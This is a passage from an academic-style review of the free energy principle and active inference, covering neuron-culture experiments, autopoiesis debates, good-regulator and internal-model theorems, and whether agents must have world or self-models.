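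This is sensible advice, but they concede that the principle imposes only "relatively modest constraints" on living systems. To explain why one species sings and another does not, they still need evolutionary and developmental biology. They assert that selection optimises models in the Bayesian sense but do not simulate it. Selection and Bayesian updating share the same mathematics, but the step from reproductive success to accurate prediction remains a hypothesis.

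### Neurons in a dish

If free energy minimisation describes living cells in general, it should describe neurons outside a brain. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, tested this on cortical neurons from rat embryos, grown over a grid of 64 electrodes. The neurons' task was like separating the voices of two people speaking at once.

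The "voices" were two hidden sources that a computer switched on and off at random. The neurons received electrical pulses through 32 electrodes, each of which carried a mixture of the two sources. When only the first source was on, each electrode in one half had a 75% chance of giving a pulse, and each electrode in the other half had a 25% chance. When only the second was on, these chances were reversed. No single electrode could therefore reliably identify a source. Each session delivered 256 patterns of pulses, one per second, and the experimenters repeated the same sequence for 100 sessions.

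Over these sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first source and others to the second. They received no reward and no separate signal indicating which source was on. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many neurons need in order to change their connections, reduced this specialisation.

*Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (2015) had already reported this kind of learning and described it as consistent with the free energy principle. *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) then tested whether the neurons' responses matched those of an ideal Bayesian observer. But a good match is weak evidence for a principle that critics say can describe any data. Isomura and colleagues accept this, so they tried to predict learning before it happened.

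The account uses a simple network model whose activity and learning both lower one cost function. Earlier work had shown that this function is equivalent to variational free energy under a particular generative model. The neurons' activity then represents a belief about which sources are on, their connection strengths represent what the network has learned about how the sources produce pulses, and their firing thresholds represent the prior probability that a source is on. These assignments make the account a process theory.

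Isomura and colleagues fitted the model to the first 10 sessions of each of 30 experiments and used it to predict the other 90 sessions. The error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and they report predicting more than 80% of the neurons' responses in session 100. This is the strongest result for any of the mergers, because the predictions could easily have been wrong. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (2025), a review, calls the experiment the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform variational Bayesian inference.

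The team could not observe the connection strengths directly and estimated them using the same network model, so the neurons' responses are the more independent test. The pulses in session 100 were also the same as those in session 1, so the model predicted how responses to a familiar sequence would change, not how the neurons would respond to a new one. The most important limit is that the learning rule makes the same predictions whether or not anyone describes it as Bayesian. Testing how well rival rules predict the later sessions from the same first 10 would help show how much of the predictive success is due to this particular rule.

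The team also treated cultures with diazepam, which makes neurons less excitable, or bicuculline, which makes them more excitable. Both drugs disrupted learning. In the model, learning worked when the prior probability of a source being on was the true 0.5 and failed when it was 0.2 or 0.8. This fits the idea that thresholds encode priors, but many theories would predict that neurons learn badly when they are much too quiet or too active.

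This experiment tested perception and learning but not action, because the neurons could not affect what they sensed. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) gave cultures a way to act by connecting them to a version of the arcade game Pong. Their system, DishBrain, used neurons from mouse embryos and from human stem cells. Each culture had about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains* (2023), a paper on the ethics of the experiment. Eight electrodes signalled the position of the ball, and activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down.

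When the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a brief, regular burst of stimulation. When it missed, the culture received unpredictable stimulation for four seconds, and the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons minimise free energy, they should learn to avoid the unpredictable stimulation by hitting the ball.

Across 399 sessions, researchers compared the average rally length in the first 5 minutes with that in the last 15. Only the cultures playing the game improved. The controls were dishes without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and simulated players whose paddles moved at random. The human cells began worse than the mouse cells but finished slightly better, and both outperformed all the controls. In further experiments, learning depended on structured feedback about the results of the culture's actions.

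The controls make it unlikely that the improvement was due to chance or faulty equipment, but it is less clear that the neurons were avoiding surprise. Stimulation after a miss lasted 40 times as long as stimulation after a hit and also differed in frequency, so the cultures might have been responding to something other than its unpredictability.

Another explanation needs no model of the game. Suppose irregular stimulation disrupts the pattern of activity the neurons have settled into, while a brief regular burst does not. The activity would then keep changing until it settled into a pattern that hits the ball. The homeostat, a machine Ross Ashby built in the 1940s, worked similarly. It changed its connections at random whenever a variable left its permitted range and stopped when the variable returned.

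An experimenter could separate these explanations by making both kinds of feedback equally long and strong and varying only how predictable they are. Specifying a generative model would also help. Isomura and colleagues used one to predict how much each response would change, whereas Kagan and colleagues predicted only that the cultures would come to control the paddle. The Kagan experiment therefore tests a consequence that active inference shares with other theories, not a detailed process theory. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares DishBrain cultures with deep reinforcement learning programs. That comparison concerns how efficiently neurons learn from limited experience, which would not settle whether they learn by avoiding surprise.

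Kagan and colleagues claim sentience in their paper's title, but they define a sentient system as one that is "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which does not require the system to feel anything. By this definition, the cultures that separated two sources were also sentient, and so is a thermostat that learns when its owners come home.

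## Whether minimising free energy captures what makes a system alive

Neurons in a dish and a thermostat may both count as sentient in Kagan and colleagues' sense, but only the neurons are alive. Autopoiesis is one well-known account of the difference. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term from the Greek words for "self" and "making" to name the defining property of living things (*From Maps to Metabolism*, 2026). *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) describes an autopoietic system as a network of processes that continuously regenerates the components that sustain it and produces its own boundary.

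A bacterium fits this description. Its metabolism turns food into new enzymes and membrane, the membrane holds the enzymes together, and the enzymes keep the metabolism running. The bacterium's structure changes as it replaces its molecules, but its organisation, the way its parts produce one another, stays the same.

Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and others built the enactive approach to mind on this idea. They add that a living system is precarious, because the processes that make it up would run down without one another. They also say it must be adaptive, meaning that it adjusts what it does as it approaches the limits of what it can survive. Autopoiesis alone would not explain this, since a cell either produces itself or doesn't, and it might keep doing so on either rich or poor sources of food.

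Bogotá, in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, illustrates the result with Varela's example of a bacterium swimming towards higher concentrations of glucose. Glucose is just a molecule until a bacterium needs it to go on producing itself. Then, from the bacterium's point of view, more glucose is better and less is worse. Enactivists call this sense-making and regard it as the simplest form of cognition. On their view, cognition does not require neurons. *From Maps to Metabolism* gives the example of *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism that contracts when disturbed but becomes less likely to contract if the disturbance is repeated.

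### The case for a merger

Friston argued in 2013 that autopoiesis follows from the free energy principle. Living things keep their surprisal low by acting through a Markov blanket, and so appear to maintain both their own structure and the blanket. In 2018, Micah Allen and Friston connected this to cognition, arguing that if an organism's internal states behave as if they held beliefs about which actions would help it survive, self-maintenance is already a kind of inference. Combining autopoiesis with the free energy principle would give enactivists equations for a theory they had mostly stated in words, and would give the free energy principle an account of what inference is for.

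Michael Kirchhoff went further and argued in the same year that the free energy principle explains the link between life and mind better than the original theory of autopoiesis does. Maturana and Varela explained an organism mainly by its internal production, which gives the environment little role. Cognition involves regulating oneself in relation to an environment and anticipating the future. A free energy account includes the environment from the start, because the organism's internal states model it, and expected free energy concerns future outcomes. Kirchhoff acknowledged that the later enactive notion of adaptivity supplies much of what he found missing. He still worried that sense-making might commit enactivists to meaningful content in even the simplest organisms, whereas he saw free energy minimisation as a purely formal process.

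Bogotá reverses this worry. If a "belief" under the free energy principle is only a correlation between a system's inside and outside, having one isn't enough for cognition either. The number of rings in a tree trunk correlates with the tree's age, but the trunk has no belief about its age. The three metal blocks described earlier also had such correlations, though nothing about the third block mattered to the first.

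### Three premises in dispute

Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer replied to the proposed merger in 2022. Their first objection is that it treats persistence as if it were self-production. A crystal that forms in a solution organises itself, holds together and lasts, but once formed it does not keep producing the processes that made it. An organism, by contrast, replaces its material while keeping its organisation. An unchanging distribution over states describes the crystal at least as well as the organism, and it does not show whether the system is making its own parts.

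They next challenge the premise that a Markov blanket is the boundary an organism makes for itself. A cell builds its membrane, but the theory takes the blanket as given. Some influences also pass straight through a physical boundary, such as ionising radiation, which can damage a cell's DNA whatever state the membrane is in. Bogotá replies that this confuses a physical boundary with a statistical one. He argues that radiation shows only that the membrane is not the blanket, and a modeller could draw the blanket elsewhere. But his reply also undermines the merger in its original form, because if an observer draws the blanket within a model, the organism cannot produce it.

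The deepest disagreement concerns the steady state. Di Paolo and his co-authors argue that living things are historical, in that what they can do changes as they develop and learn. Someone who learns to drive acquires new skills, new dangers and new reasons to pay attention to things she used to ignore, rather than just entering another state that was always available. In mathematical terms, the variables and the laws connecting them can change. Adaptivity requires such changes, since an organism heading for disaster has to alter the tendencies that are taking it there. A fixed distribution over a fixed set of states can't represent this.

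A caterpillar that becomes a moth illustrates the problem. Suppose it eats leaves for 30 days and then, as a moth, drinks nectar for 10. In a single distribution covering all its feeding days, leaves have a probability of 0.75 and a surprisal of 0.29 nats, while nectar has a probability of 0.25 and a surprisal of 1.39 nats. The moth would therefore lower its surprisal by going back to leaves, which it can no longer chew. Adding the stage of life to the model makes nectar the expected food for the moth, but the insect passes through each stage only once, so there is no steady state within its lifetime. The philosopher Andy Clark has suggested looking at whole life cycles instead. A steady state might exist over many generations, but it would describe the persistence of the lineage rather than of the individual insect.

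### Pendulums, power grids and people

Kathryn Nave, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, makes a more general objection in *Every body's gotta eat* (2022). She argues that the free energy principle reduces a living thing's autonomy to stability, which a pendulum also has. When pushed, a hanging pendulum swings, loses energy to friction and returns to rest. Ross Ashby had already accepted the comparison. He thought that any machine going to equilibrium was "selecting" a state, and that only the scale of the process made some cases interesting. Nave thinks people differ from pendulums in more than scale.

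Her main example is the centre near Reading that controls Britain's electricity grid. It monitors millions of sensors, uses artificial intelligence to forecast demand, and calls on reserves to hold the supply at 400 kilovolts. It depends partly on its own success, because its computers need electricity and its backup generators could run for only a limited time in a blackout. But if the power failed, its copper wires and silicon chips would remain intact, and it could carry on as before once the supply returned. A cell has to keep acting in order to exist, because without energy it loses the enzymes and membrane it would need to start again.

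Nave also rejects the usual enactive definition of autonomy, a closed network of precarious processes that depend on one another. The water cycle comes close to meeting this definition, since evaporation, rain and rivers sustain one another, but few people now think the weather has purposes. She prefers closure of constraints, an idea from the theoretical biologists Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme does with a chemical reaction. In an organism, the constraints direct energy into rebuilding one another. The water cycle lacks this closure because mountains constrain where rain falls, but the rain does not rebuild them.

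According to Nave, proponents of the free energy principle must either treat goals as a convenient way of talking, about people as well as pendulums, or attribute real goals to pendulums, which she calls "mathematically-motivated animism". Her 2025 book, *A Drive to Survive*, develops this criticism. The Transmitter's *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?* reports that she still finds constraint closure more promising.

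Dormant organisms are a problem for Nave's contrast. A bacterial spore can survive for years with almost no metabolism and then revive when water and food return, much as the control centre would restart after a blackout. Nave could answer that a living cell built the spore and that the revived bacterium repairs its own damage, whereas engineers replace the control centre's worn-out chips. This answer seems right, but it makes self-production more important than how quickly a system would fall apart.

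### What the replies concede

Bogotá points out that Di Paolo and his co-authors criticise only the version of the free energy principle that assumes a steady state. The path-based version assigns probabilities to whole histories, so it can handle the caterpillar: eating leaves, pupating and then drinking nectar is a normal history for such an insect. Proponents of this version speak of "Red Queen dynamics", after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in place.

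Accepting this reply means giving up the unchanging distribution that was supposed to characterise anything that persists. It also means losing the most direct account of where a system's goals come from, since proponents had interpreted the steady state as the goal. The goal could instead be a probable path, but predators and disease kill most caterpillars, so if the probabilities reflect what really happens, an early death is an ordinary path with low surprisal. Nave quotes Friston's advice to organisms as "avoid surprises and you will last longer", but for a caterpillar, lasting long enough to become a moth may itself be surprising. A modeller can restrict the distribution to caterpillars that survive, but that assumes survival instead of explaining it.

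The path-based version still needs equations for how the system changes. This requirement is reasonable for metamorphosis, which every generation repeats, but harder to meet when the possibilities themselves are new, as they were for the first people to drive cars. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* treats this kind of change as a separate problem from self-production, and Nave doubts that any fixed set of equations could specify in advance what an organism might come to do.

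Bogotá also suggests that a system may tend towards a steady state without ever reaching it, because its surroundings keep disturbing it. He adds that the assumption may be useful for simple organisms, such as bacteria, even if it is too restrictive for complex ones. This is a sensible defence of a modelling technique, but it doesn't support a principle about all living things.

Another reply is to accept that many systems minimise free energy and look for what is special about some of them. In *Path Integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things*, also from 2022, Friston and colleagues distinguish inert things, which have no active states, from active ones. They call an active thing "strange" if its inside has no direct access to its own actions and has to infer them from what it senses. We can therefore describe a strange thing as having beliefs about what it is doing, which means it may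 be able to plan. Kirchhoff and colleagues similarly distinguished "mere" from "adaptive" active inference.

Anyone who accepts these classifications can answer the objection that the theory implies every pendulum plans, but must also accept that minimising free energy is not enough for agency in any demanding sense. The classifications also do not match the division between living and non-living things. A robot could infer its own movements from sensors in its joints and plan with them, while a bacterium might steer towards sugar by a chemical reflex, without representing its own actions.

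The remaining reply is that the principle was never meant to define life. Da Costa and other proponents treat it as a description, not an empirical hypothesis. Bogotá recommends that biologists identify an organism by its self-production before drawing a Markov blanket to model it. The organism makes sense of its world, and biologists describe it as if it were making inferences. This is the most defensible way to combine the principle with the theory of autopoiesis, but it relies on autopoiesis to determine what is alive. It is also much weaker than the claim in *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) that minimising free energy is a physical necessity for anything that persists as a distinguishable entity.

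Some proponents would rather give up the distinction between living and non-living systems. Bogotá quotes a 2022 paper by Ramstead and colleagues that compares drawing a principled division between the two to believing in an *élan vital*, the special life force proposed by vitalists. But a biologist can hold that life is a distinctive arrangement of ordinary chemistry, such as self-production, without believing in a life force.

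### Five cases

The table applies four criteria to five systems. The first is stability, which a free energy description can capture. Enactivists and Nave rely on the next two, and the last separates planners from other systems.

| System | Recovers from small disturbances | Falls apart if its activity stops | Makes and repairs its own parts | Compares possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Yes | No | No | No |
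| Candle flame | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes, unless dormant | Yes | Probably not |
| Caterpillar and moth | Yes, within each stage | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Robot that recharges itself | Yes | No | No | If designed to |

A candle flame shows why precariousness is not enough to make something alive. A flame melts the wax that feeds it, regains its shape after a draught and vanishes if it stops burning, but someone had to supply the wick and the wax. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) observes that most structures sustained by a flow of energy last only while something outside them maintains the right conditions. Needing outside food doesn't rule out being alive, since bacteria need it too, but unlike a flame, a bacterium uses the energy to build the equipment that captures more of it.

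The robot's preference prior might favour a charged battery, so that it plans a route to the charging dock whenever the charge gets low. Active inference describes this behaviour better than it describes the bacterium's. But if the robot misses the dock, it merely stops, and it can resume a year later when someone plugs it in. Simulating a metabolism on its computer would not change this. *Life as Plasmas* cites Lerchner's argument that such a simulation advances because voltages cross thresholds in a chip, not because anything would disintegrate if it stopped.

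On the enactive view, glucose is good for a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to keep producing itself, and this standard does not depend on an observer. It does not follow that the bacterium cares about glucose, or has a point of view at all, so the enactive view has a gap too. Nave expects her argument to leave determined sceptics unconvinced. But a description in terms of free energy does not provide even an observer-independent standard of what is good for a system, since it assigns a preferred state to the pendulum just as readily as to the bacterium.

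The free energy principle cannot distinguish living from non-living agents unless someone adds a criterion such as self-production. Whether organisms and machines both count as agents depends on how we define an agent. A moth and a robot may both qualify if an agent is anything whose behaviour we can explain by its beliefs, preferences and plans, but only the moth qualifies if an agent must act to keep itself in existence. An engineer could delete the robot's preference for a full battery without changing its body. Nobody could remove a bacterium's need for food in this way, because the need comes from how the bacterium is made. A machine that continually built and repaired itself from raw materials would also have such needs, so the second definition excludes present-day robots but not machines in principle.

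## Whether an agent must have a model

Proponents of active inference use "model" in two senses. A system *is* a model of its surroundings if its structure or behaviour mirrors theirs. A tide clock's hand, for example, goes round once every 12 hours and 25 minutes, in step with the tides, although the clock never senses the sea. A system *has* a model if an observer can interpret its states as beliefs that change with the evidence, as a sailor's beliefs about the tide do when she looks at the water.

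The theory relies on both senses. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Friston's 2013 remark that an agent does not have a model of its world but is one. The animal at the junction does have a model, because it updates its beliefs about the food and plans with them. A programmer supplied the model in that example, and active inference assumes one from the start. A proof that successful agents must have models would give the theory stronger support.

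### Conant and Ashby's theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove the claim in their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They hoped to show engineers that building a model was compulsory, and to give the study of the brain a theoretical basis.

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a regulator responds to events in a system, and the event and the response together determine an outcome. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be cold or mild, and a heater can run high or low. The room is comfortable if the heater runs high on a cold day or low on a mild one. Otherwise it is too hot or too cold. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes. A heater that always suits the weather makes the room comfortable every day, so the entropy is zero.

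Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator is a function from the system's events to the regulator's responses. Suppose the heater runs low on mild days but picks a setting at random on cold ones. The room is then comfortable 75% of the time and cold 25%, and the entropy is 0.56 nats. Making two probabilities more unequal always lowers entropy, so the heater could lower it by choosing high more often on cold days. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to an event only if every response it uses leads to the same outcome, and then it can drop all but one without changing any outcome. The simplest optimal regulator thus has one response to each event, which makes it a function. Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system.

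They proved only that a regulator gains nothing by acting at random, a much weaker claim than the title's. They concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". Richens and colleagues add that the function may assign the same action to every event. If a room were so well insulated that low heat kept it comfortable in any weather, a heater stuck on low would satisfy the theorem, but its setting would carry no information about the weather. A heater that left the room equally freezing every day would also count as optimal, because an outcome that never varies has no entropy. John Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" in mathematics.

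In the theorem, the response can also depend directly on the event, so the regulator has nothing hidden to infer. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version for a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment, but the goal is still low entropy.

### The internal model principle

Control theory has a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham established for linear systems in the 1970s. Under this principle, a controller that must cancel a certain kind of disturbance exactly has to contain a model of how that disturbance behaves. Suppose a house steadily loses 2 kilowatts of heat. A controller that supplies 1 kilowatt for every degree below the target will leave the house 2 degrees too cold, because at the target it would supply nothing. Another controller keeps raising the heat while the house is too cold and lowering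 it while the house is too warm, and stops adjusting only when the error is zero. By then it is supplying 2 kilowatts, and its stored setting stays constant by itself, as the heat loss does.

According to the principle, any controller that exactly cancels constant disturbances, even if the house changes slightly, must contain a store of this kind, called an integrator. A controller that cancels a regular oscillation must contain an oscillator of the same frequency. Ruffini (2025) notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that a simple on/off thermostat has no integrator, so the temperature keeps swinging around the target.

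Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate a more abstract version of the principle with four assumptions:

- An environment that nothing else influences disturbs a plant, which is the thing to be regulated. The controller observes the plant and acts on it.
- Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
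- Once it is there, the controller's changes no longer depend on what it observes.
- Once it is there, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

In this version, a model is a map that still holds as the thing modelled changes. For the tide clock, the map takes each state of the sea to a position of the hand. Many states, with different waves and currents, go to the same position. We get the same result whether we let the sea change for an hour and then look up the position, or look up the position first and then move the hand on by an hour.

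Baltieri and colleagues doubt two of the assumptions. A controller that faces random disturbances has to keep reacting to them, so it always depends on its observations, as does an ordinary thermostat. They also find it hard to justify pairing each state of the environment with one state of the whole system. Without that pairing, the controller still models the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself, but not necessarily the environment alone.

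Baltieri and colleagues' new result connects this kind of model to Bayesian inference. Each position of the clock's hand corresponds to a set of possible states of the sea, and an observer can treat that set as the clock's belief. They prove that such beliefs change like those of a Bayesian reasoner who considers only which states are possible, not how probable they are. The reasoner can't distinguish states of the sea that share a hand position.

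So a system that is a model, in the sense used in control theory, also has a model. But its reasoning is very limited, because no observation changes its belief. The tide clock, for example, would run as usual during a storm surge. Active inference needs agents that learn from what they sense, and the internal model principle gives no reason to expect such learning.

### Beliefs from states a system never leaves

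*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that needs much weaker assumptions and takes observations into account. In its setup, time passes in discrete steps and nothing is random. The agent's state, x, determines its action, r(x). The action and the environment's state, y, together determine the environment's next state, y′, and a sensor reading, s. The agent then moves to a new state, u(x, s).

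An observer chooses a good set, G, which contains the pairs (x, y) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a regulating set, R, which is a non-empty set of pairs that the system never leaves once inside. The definition doesn't require the system to reach R from outside.

For each state of the agent, let ψ(x) be the set of environment states that occur with it in R:

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

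The observer interprets ψ(x) as the agent's belief that the environment is in one of these states. The theorem is that the system never leaves R if and only if these beliefs update consistently.

To see what consistency requires, imagine a person who knows that the environment is in some set B. She takes an action, a, and receives a reading, s. She works out what each state in B would have led to and discards any result that would have come with a different reading. The set that remains is update(B, a, s). She may also forget some of what she has learned, so her new belief can be larger than this set but must contain it. The agent's beliefs are consistent if, for every x and s:

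update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

The proof restates one condition in different words:

1. The system never leaves R. In other words, every pair (x, y) in R leads to another pair in R, (u(x, s), y′).
2. By the definition of ψ, this means that whenever y is in ψ(x), y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)).
3. Take all the states in ψ(x) that produce the same reading, s. Their successors make up update(ψ(x), r(x), s), so this set lies inside ψ(u(x, s)).

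Each step also works in reverse, so consistent beliefs imply a set that the system never leaves.

Goals translate in the same way. Let φ(x) be the set of environment states that occur with x in G. Then R lies inside G exactly when ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x, which means everything the agent considers possible is acceptable to it. An observer can therefore interpret any good regulator as having a model of its environment and believing that its goal is met. Goals and beliefs remain separate, as in the standard planning agent, and they agree only because the agent is succeeding. The theorem doesn't justify attributing beliefs to the greenhouse controller whose heating has failed.

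### A thermostat and a doorstop

Suppose the temperature of a room rises by 1 in each time step if the heater is on and falls by 1 if it is off, but never goes below 1 or above 4. The thermostat then reads the new temperature and turns the heater on if the reading is 2 or less and off if it is 3 or more.

If the goal is to keep the temperature at 2 or 3, only one regulating set exists. From (on, 2), the room warms to 3 and the heater turns off; from (off, 3), the room cools to 2 and the heater turns on. The system alternates between these two pairs forever, so "on" can be read as the belief that the temperature is 2, and "off" as the belief that it is 3.

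If any temperature is acceptable, the observer can choose the larger set (on, 1), (on, 2), (off, 3) and (off, 4). "On" then means "1 or 2", and "off" means "3 or 4". The table shows how these beliefs update.

| Heater and belief before | New reading | What the reading implies | Heater and belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| On: 1 or 2 | 2 | The temperature is 2 | On: 1 or 2 |
| On: 1 or 2 | 3 | The temperature is 3 | Off: 3 or 4 |
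| Off: 3 or 4 | 3 | The temperature is 3 | Off: 3 or 4 |
| Off: 3 or 4 | 2 | The temperature is 2 | On: 1 or 2 |

In every row the thermostat loses some information, because the reading gives the exact temperature and the new belief does not. But the readings now make a difference, whereas with the smaller set the thermostat's beliefs already determined what each reading would be.

The wiring is the same in both cases. The thermostat's "beliefs" depend on the set the observer chooses, and Virgo and colleagues stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system. The observer also decides where the agent ends and what it is trying to do. The thermostat's behaviour still rules out some interpretations, although it leaves several open. Suppose "on" meant that the temperature was exactly 3. The room would warm to 4, where the heater would go off, and then cool through 3 to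 2, where the heater would come on again. "On" would then have to allow for a temperature of 2 as well.

A doorstop is a simpler case. It regulates the door by holding it open, but it has only one state, so its belief never changes. That belief is the whole of R, roughly "the world is in one of the states in which the door stays open". Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial, and use the idea to explain how simple robots perform tasks without any apparent model. At the other extreme they place a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. The two-state thermostat is much closer to the doorstop, but they leave open how to measure this.

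A trivial model satisfies the theorem, so the theorem doesn't support any claim that a cell or an animal has a rich one. A biologist making that claim would have to show how the organism's states change with its surroundings.

The good set can also concern the agent's own state. An animal's state includes its body temperature, and G might contain every pair in which the body is between 36 and 38 degrees, whatever the weather. But ψ still assigns beliefs about the environment. If the animal shivers only when it is cold outside, ψ assigns to shivering the belief that it is cold outside. A system that regulates itself is therefore assigned a model of its environment, but it would have a model of itself only if some of its states represented its other states.

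Virgo and colleagues suggest that G could consist of all the states in which a system still exists. This would connect their theorem to autopoiesis and might give organisms a goal that no observer has to choose. However, they consider describing self-production mathematically a challenge beyond their paper.

Virgo and colleagues' work grew partly out of trying to understand Friston's argument about persistence without its approximations and technical assumptions. The belief map ψ resembles the synchronisation map in that argument, but ψ exists for every good regulator, whereas some rows of metal blocks had no synchronisation map. One disadvantage is that ψ's beliefs contain no probabilities, so they have no free energy to minimise. The researchers do not know whether the two results are precisely related, and say it is not obvious how to extend theirs to systems with random fluctuations.

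### Regulation as compression

Ruffini judges a regulator by how much simpler it makes the world's behaviour. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record of that behaviour is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the record. A record of a steady temperature is therefore less complex than one of irregular changes. Let Δ be the record's complexity with the regulator off minus its complexity with the regulator on. A regulator is good if Δ is positive. It contains a model of the world if the two share information, M, so that knowing the regulator's program would let someone describe the world's program in fewer bits.

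His main theorem concerns an observer who initially considers simpler programs more probable. Once this observer has seen the record, the probability of any particular combination of world and regulator is at most:

C × 2^M × 2^(−Δ)

C is a constant, and this limit halves for each bit by which the shared information falls short of Δ. Ruffini assumes that the world and the regulator are deterministic programs that interact for a fixed time with no outside influence. He doesn't require exact regulation, so the on/off thermostat qualifies. He says it has a very compressed model in which heating raises the temperature. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper estimate.

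Ruffini concludes that a large Δ makes it very likely that the regulator carries information about the world. This step looks doubtful, because the limit applies to one combination at a time. Suppose a brick rests on the mute button of a radio. Without the brick, an hour of static might take a billion bits to describe, while silence takes almost none, so Δ is very large. But the brick's program, "keep pressing", is very short, and it cannot share more information with the radio than it contains. An observer who favours simplicity would consider any one radio with its own hour of static extremely improbable, as the theorem requires. But there are so many possible radios like this that together they need not be improbable.

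The brick is much like the doorstop, since its success comes from how the radio works. For active inference, Ruffini's Δ could usefully measure how much a regulator achieves on a single run, without assumptions about linearity or noise, but it is less convincing as a measure of how much information the regulator contains about the system it regulates.

### World models recovered from behaviour

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid trivial models by requiring agents to achieve many different goals. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. They assume a finite environment in which the agent can see the current state, has at least two actions available, and can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the transition probabilities never change.

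A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the living room and returning to the charger, or a choice between such sequences. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth, n. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of a transition, the agent's behaviour then determines an estimate of P whose error is at most:

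√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for goals of depth 51 and 0.053 for goals of depth 201. Even an agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 5,001 would have to encode P to within 0.1. When P is small, the error can still be large compared with P, so an agent may know little about rare events.

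The proof is a method for extracting the estimate. Suppose a robot is learning about a stiff door that opens on 30% of attempts. Richens and colleagues give the robot the goal of trying the door 100 times and having it open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot must commit to one of these outcomes by its actions. A competent robot bets on more than 10 openings if r is 10, and on 60 or fewer if r is 60. The best bet changes when r reaches 30, the median number of openings, so anyone who watches the robot as r increases can estimate the probability as 0.3. A less competent robot may change its bet too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. The method needs only a small set of such goals for each transition.

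Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method for recovering a model from an agent, using a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on increasingly long records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

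A second theorem shows that an agent pursuing only immediate results can choose perfectly without revealing anything about the transition probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is best. The thermostat similarly reacts to each reading and has a single goal, so this work does not imply that it contains a world model, even though an observer can attribute beliefs to it.

Richens and colleagues recover the environment's actual probabilities to within a bounded error, using a method that works for every agent that meets their conditions. They contrast this with theorems that fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent's choices. One can sometimes fit both to an agent that acts completely at random, so a fit doesn't show that the agent has learned anything. The same caution applies when a researcher fits a generative model to an animal's behaviour.

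Their result shows that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also covers only environments that the agent can fully observe. Active inference is mainly about agents that must infer hidden causes, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what such agents would have to learn about those causes.

They count active inference among the theories that assume agents have world models, and propose assuming a level of competence instead, since researchers can measure competence. If an animal or machine achieves many long-term goals, researchers could then support with evidence the claim that it has a world model, which active inference assumes. The argument does not favour active inference over its rivals, because an equally competent reinforcement learning agent would also have to encode a world model, even if it never built an explicit one. The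 argument also does not support the claim that simpler systems, such as single cells, have world models, unless someone shows that they can achieve a similar range of goals.

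## What it is for an agent to model itself

An agent has a self-model only if something in its model stands for its own body, actions or inference. A model can belong to an agent without representing that agent, just as a tourist's street map need not show where she is. Proponents of active inference call an agent self-evidencing if it perceives and acts to gather evidence for its own model, which it can do without having a self-model.

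Gathering evidence for a model is the same as lowering surprisal. Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, argues that every system that keeps returning to the same characteristic states does this. His simplest example is a drop of oil in water, which keeps a measurable diameter, whereas a drop of ink disperses. The "self" in "self-evidencing" therefore refers to the system whose model gains the evidence, and the model need not be about that system.

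A bacterium can gather evidence for its model without modelling itself. Suppose its model has one hidden variable, whether the sugar around it is rising or falling, and assigns a probability of 80% to rising sugar. Rising sugar then has a surprisal of 0.22 nats, and falling sugar has a surprisal of 1.61 nats. The bacterium swims straight on while the sugar rises and turns in a random direction when it falls, so it senses rising sugar more often and gathers evidence for its model. Nothing in the model represents the bacterium. If a current carries sugar towards it, the bacterium responds as it would if it had swum towards the sugar.

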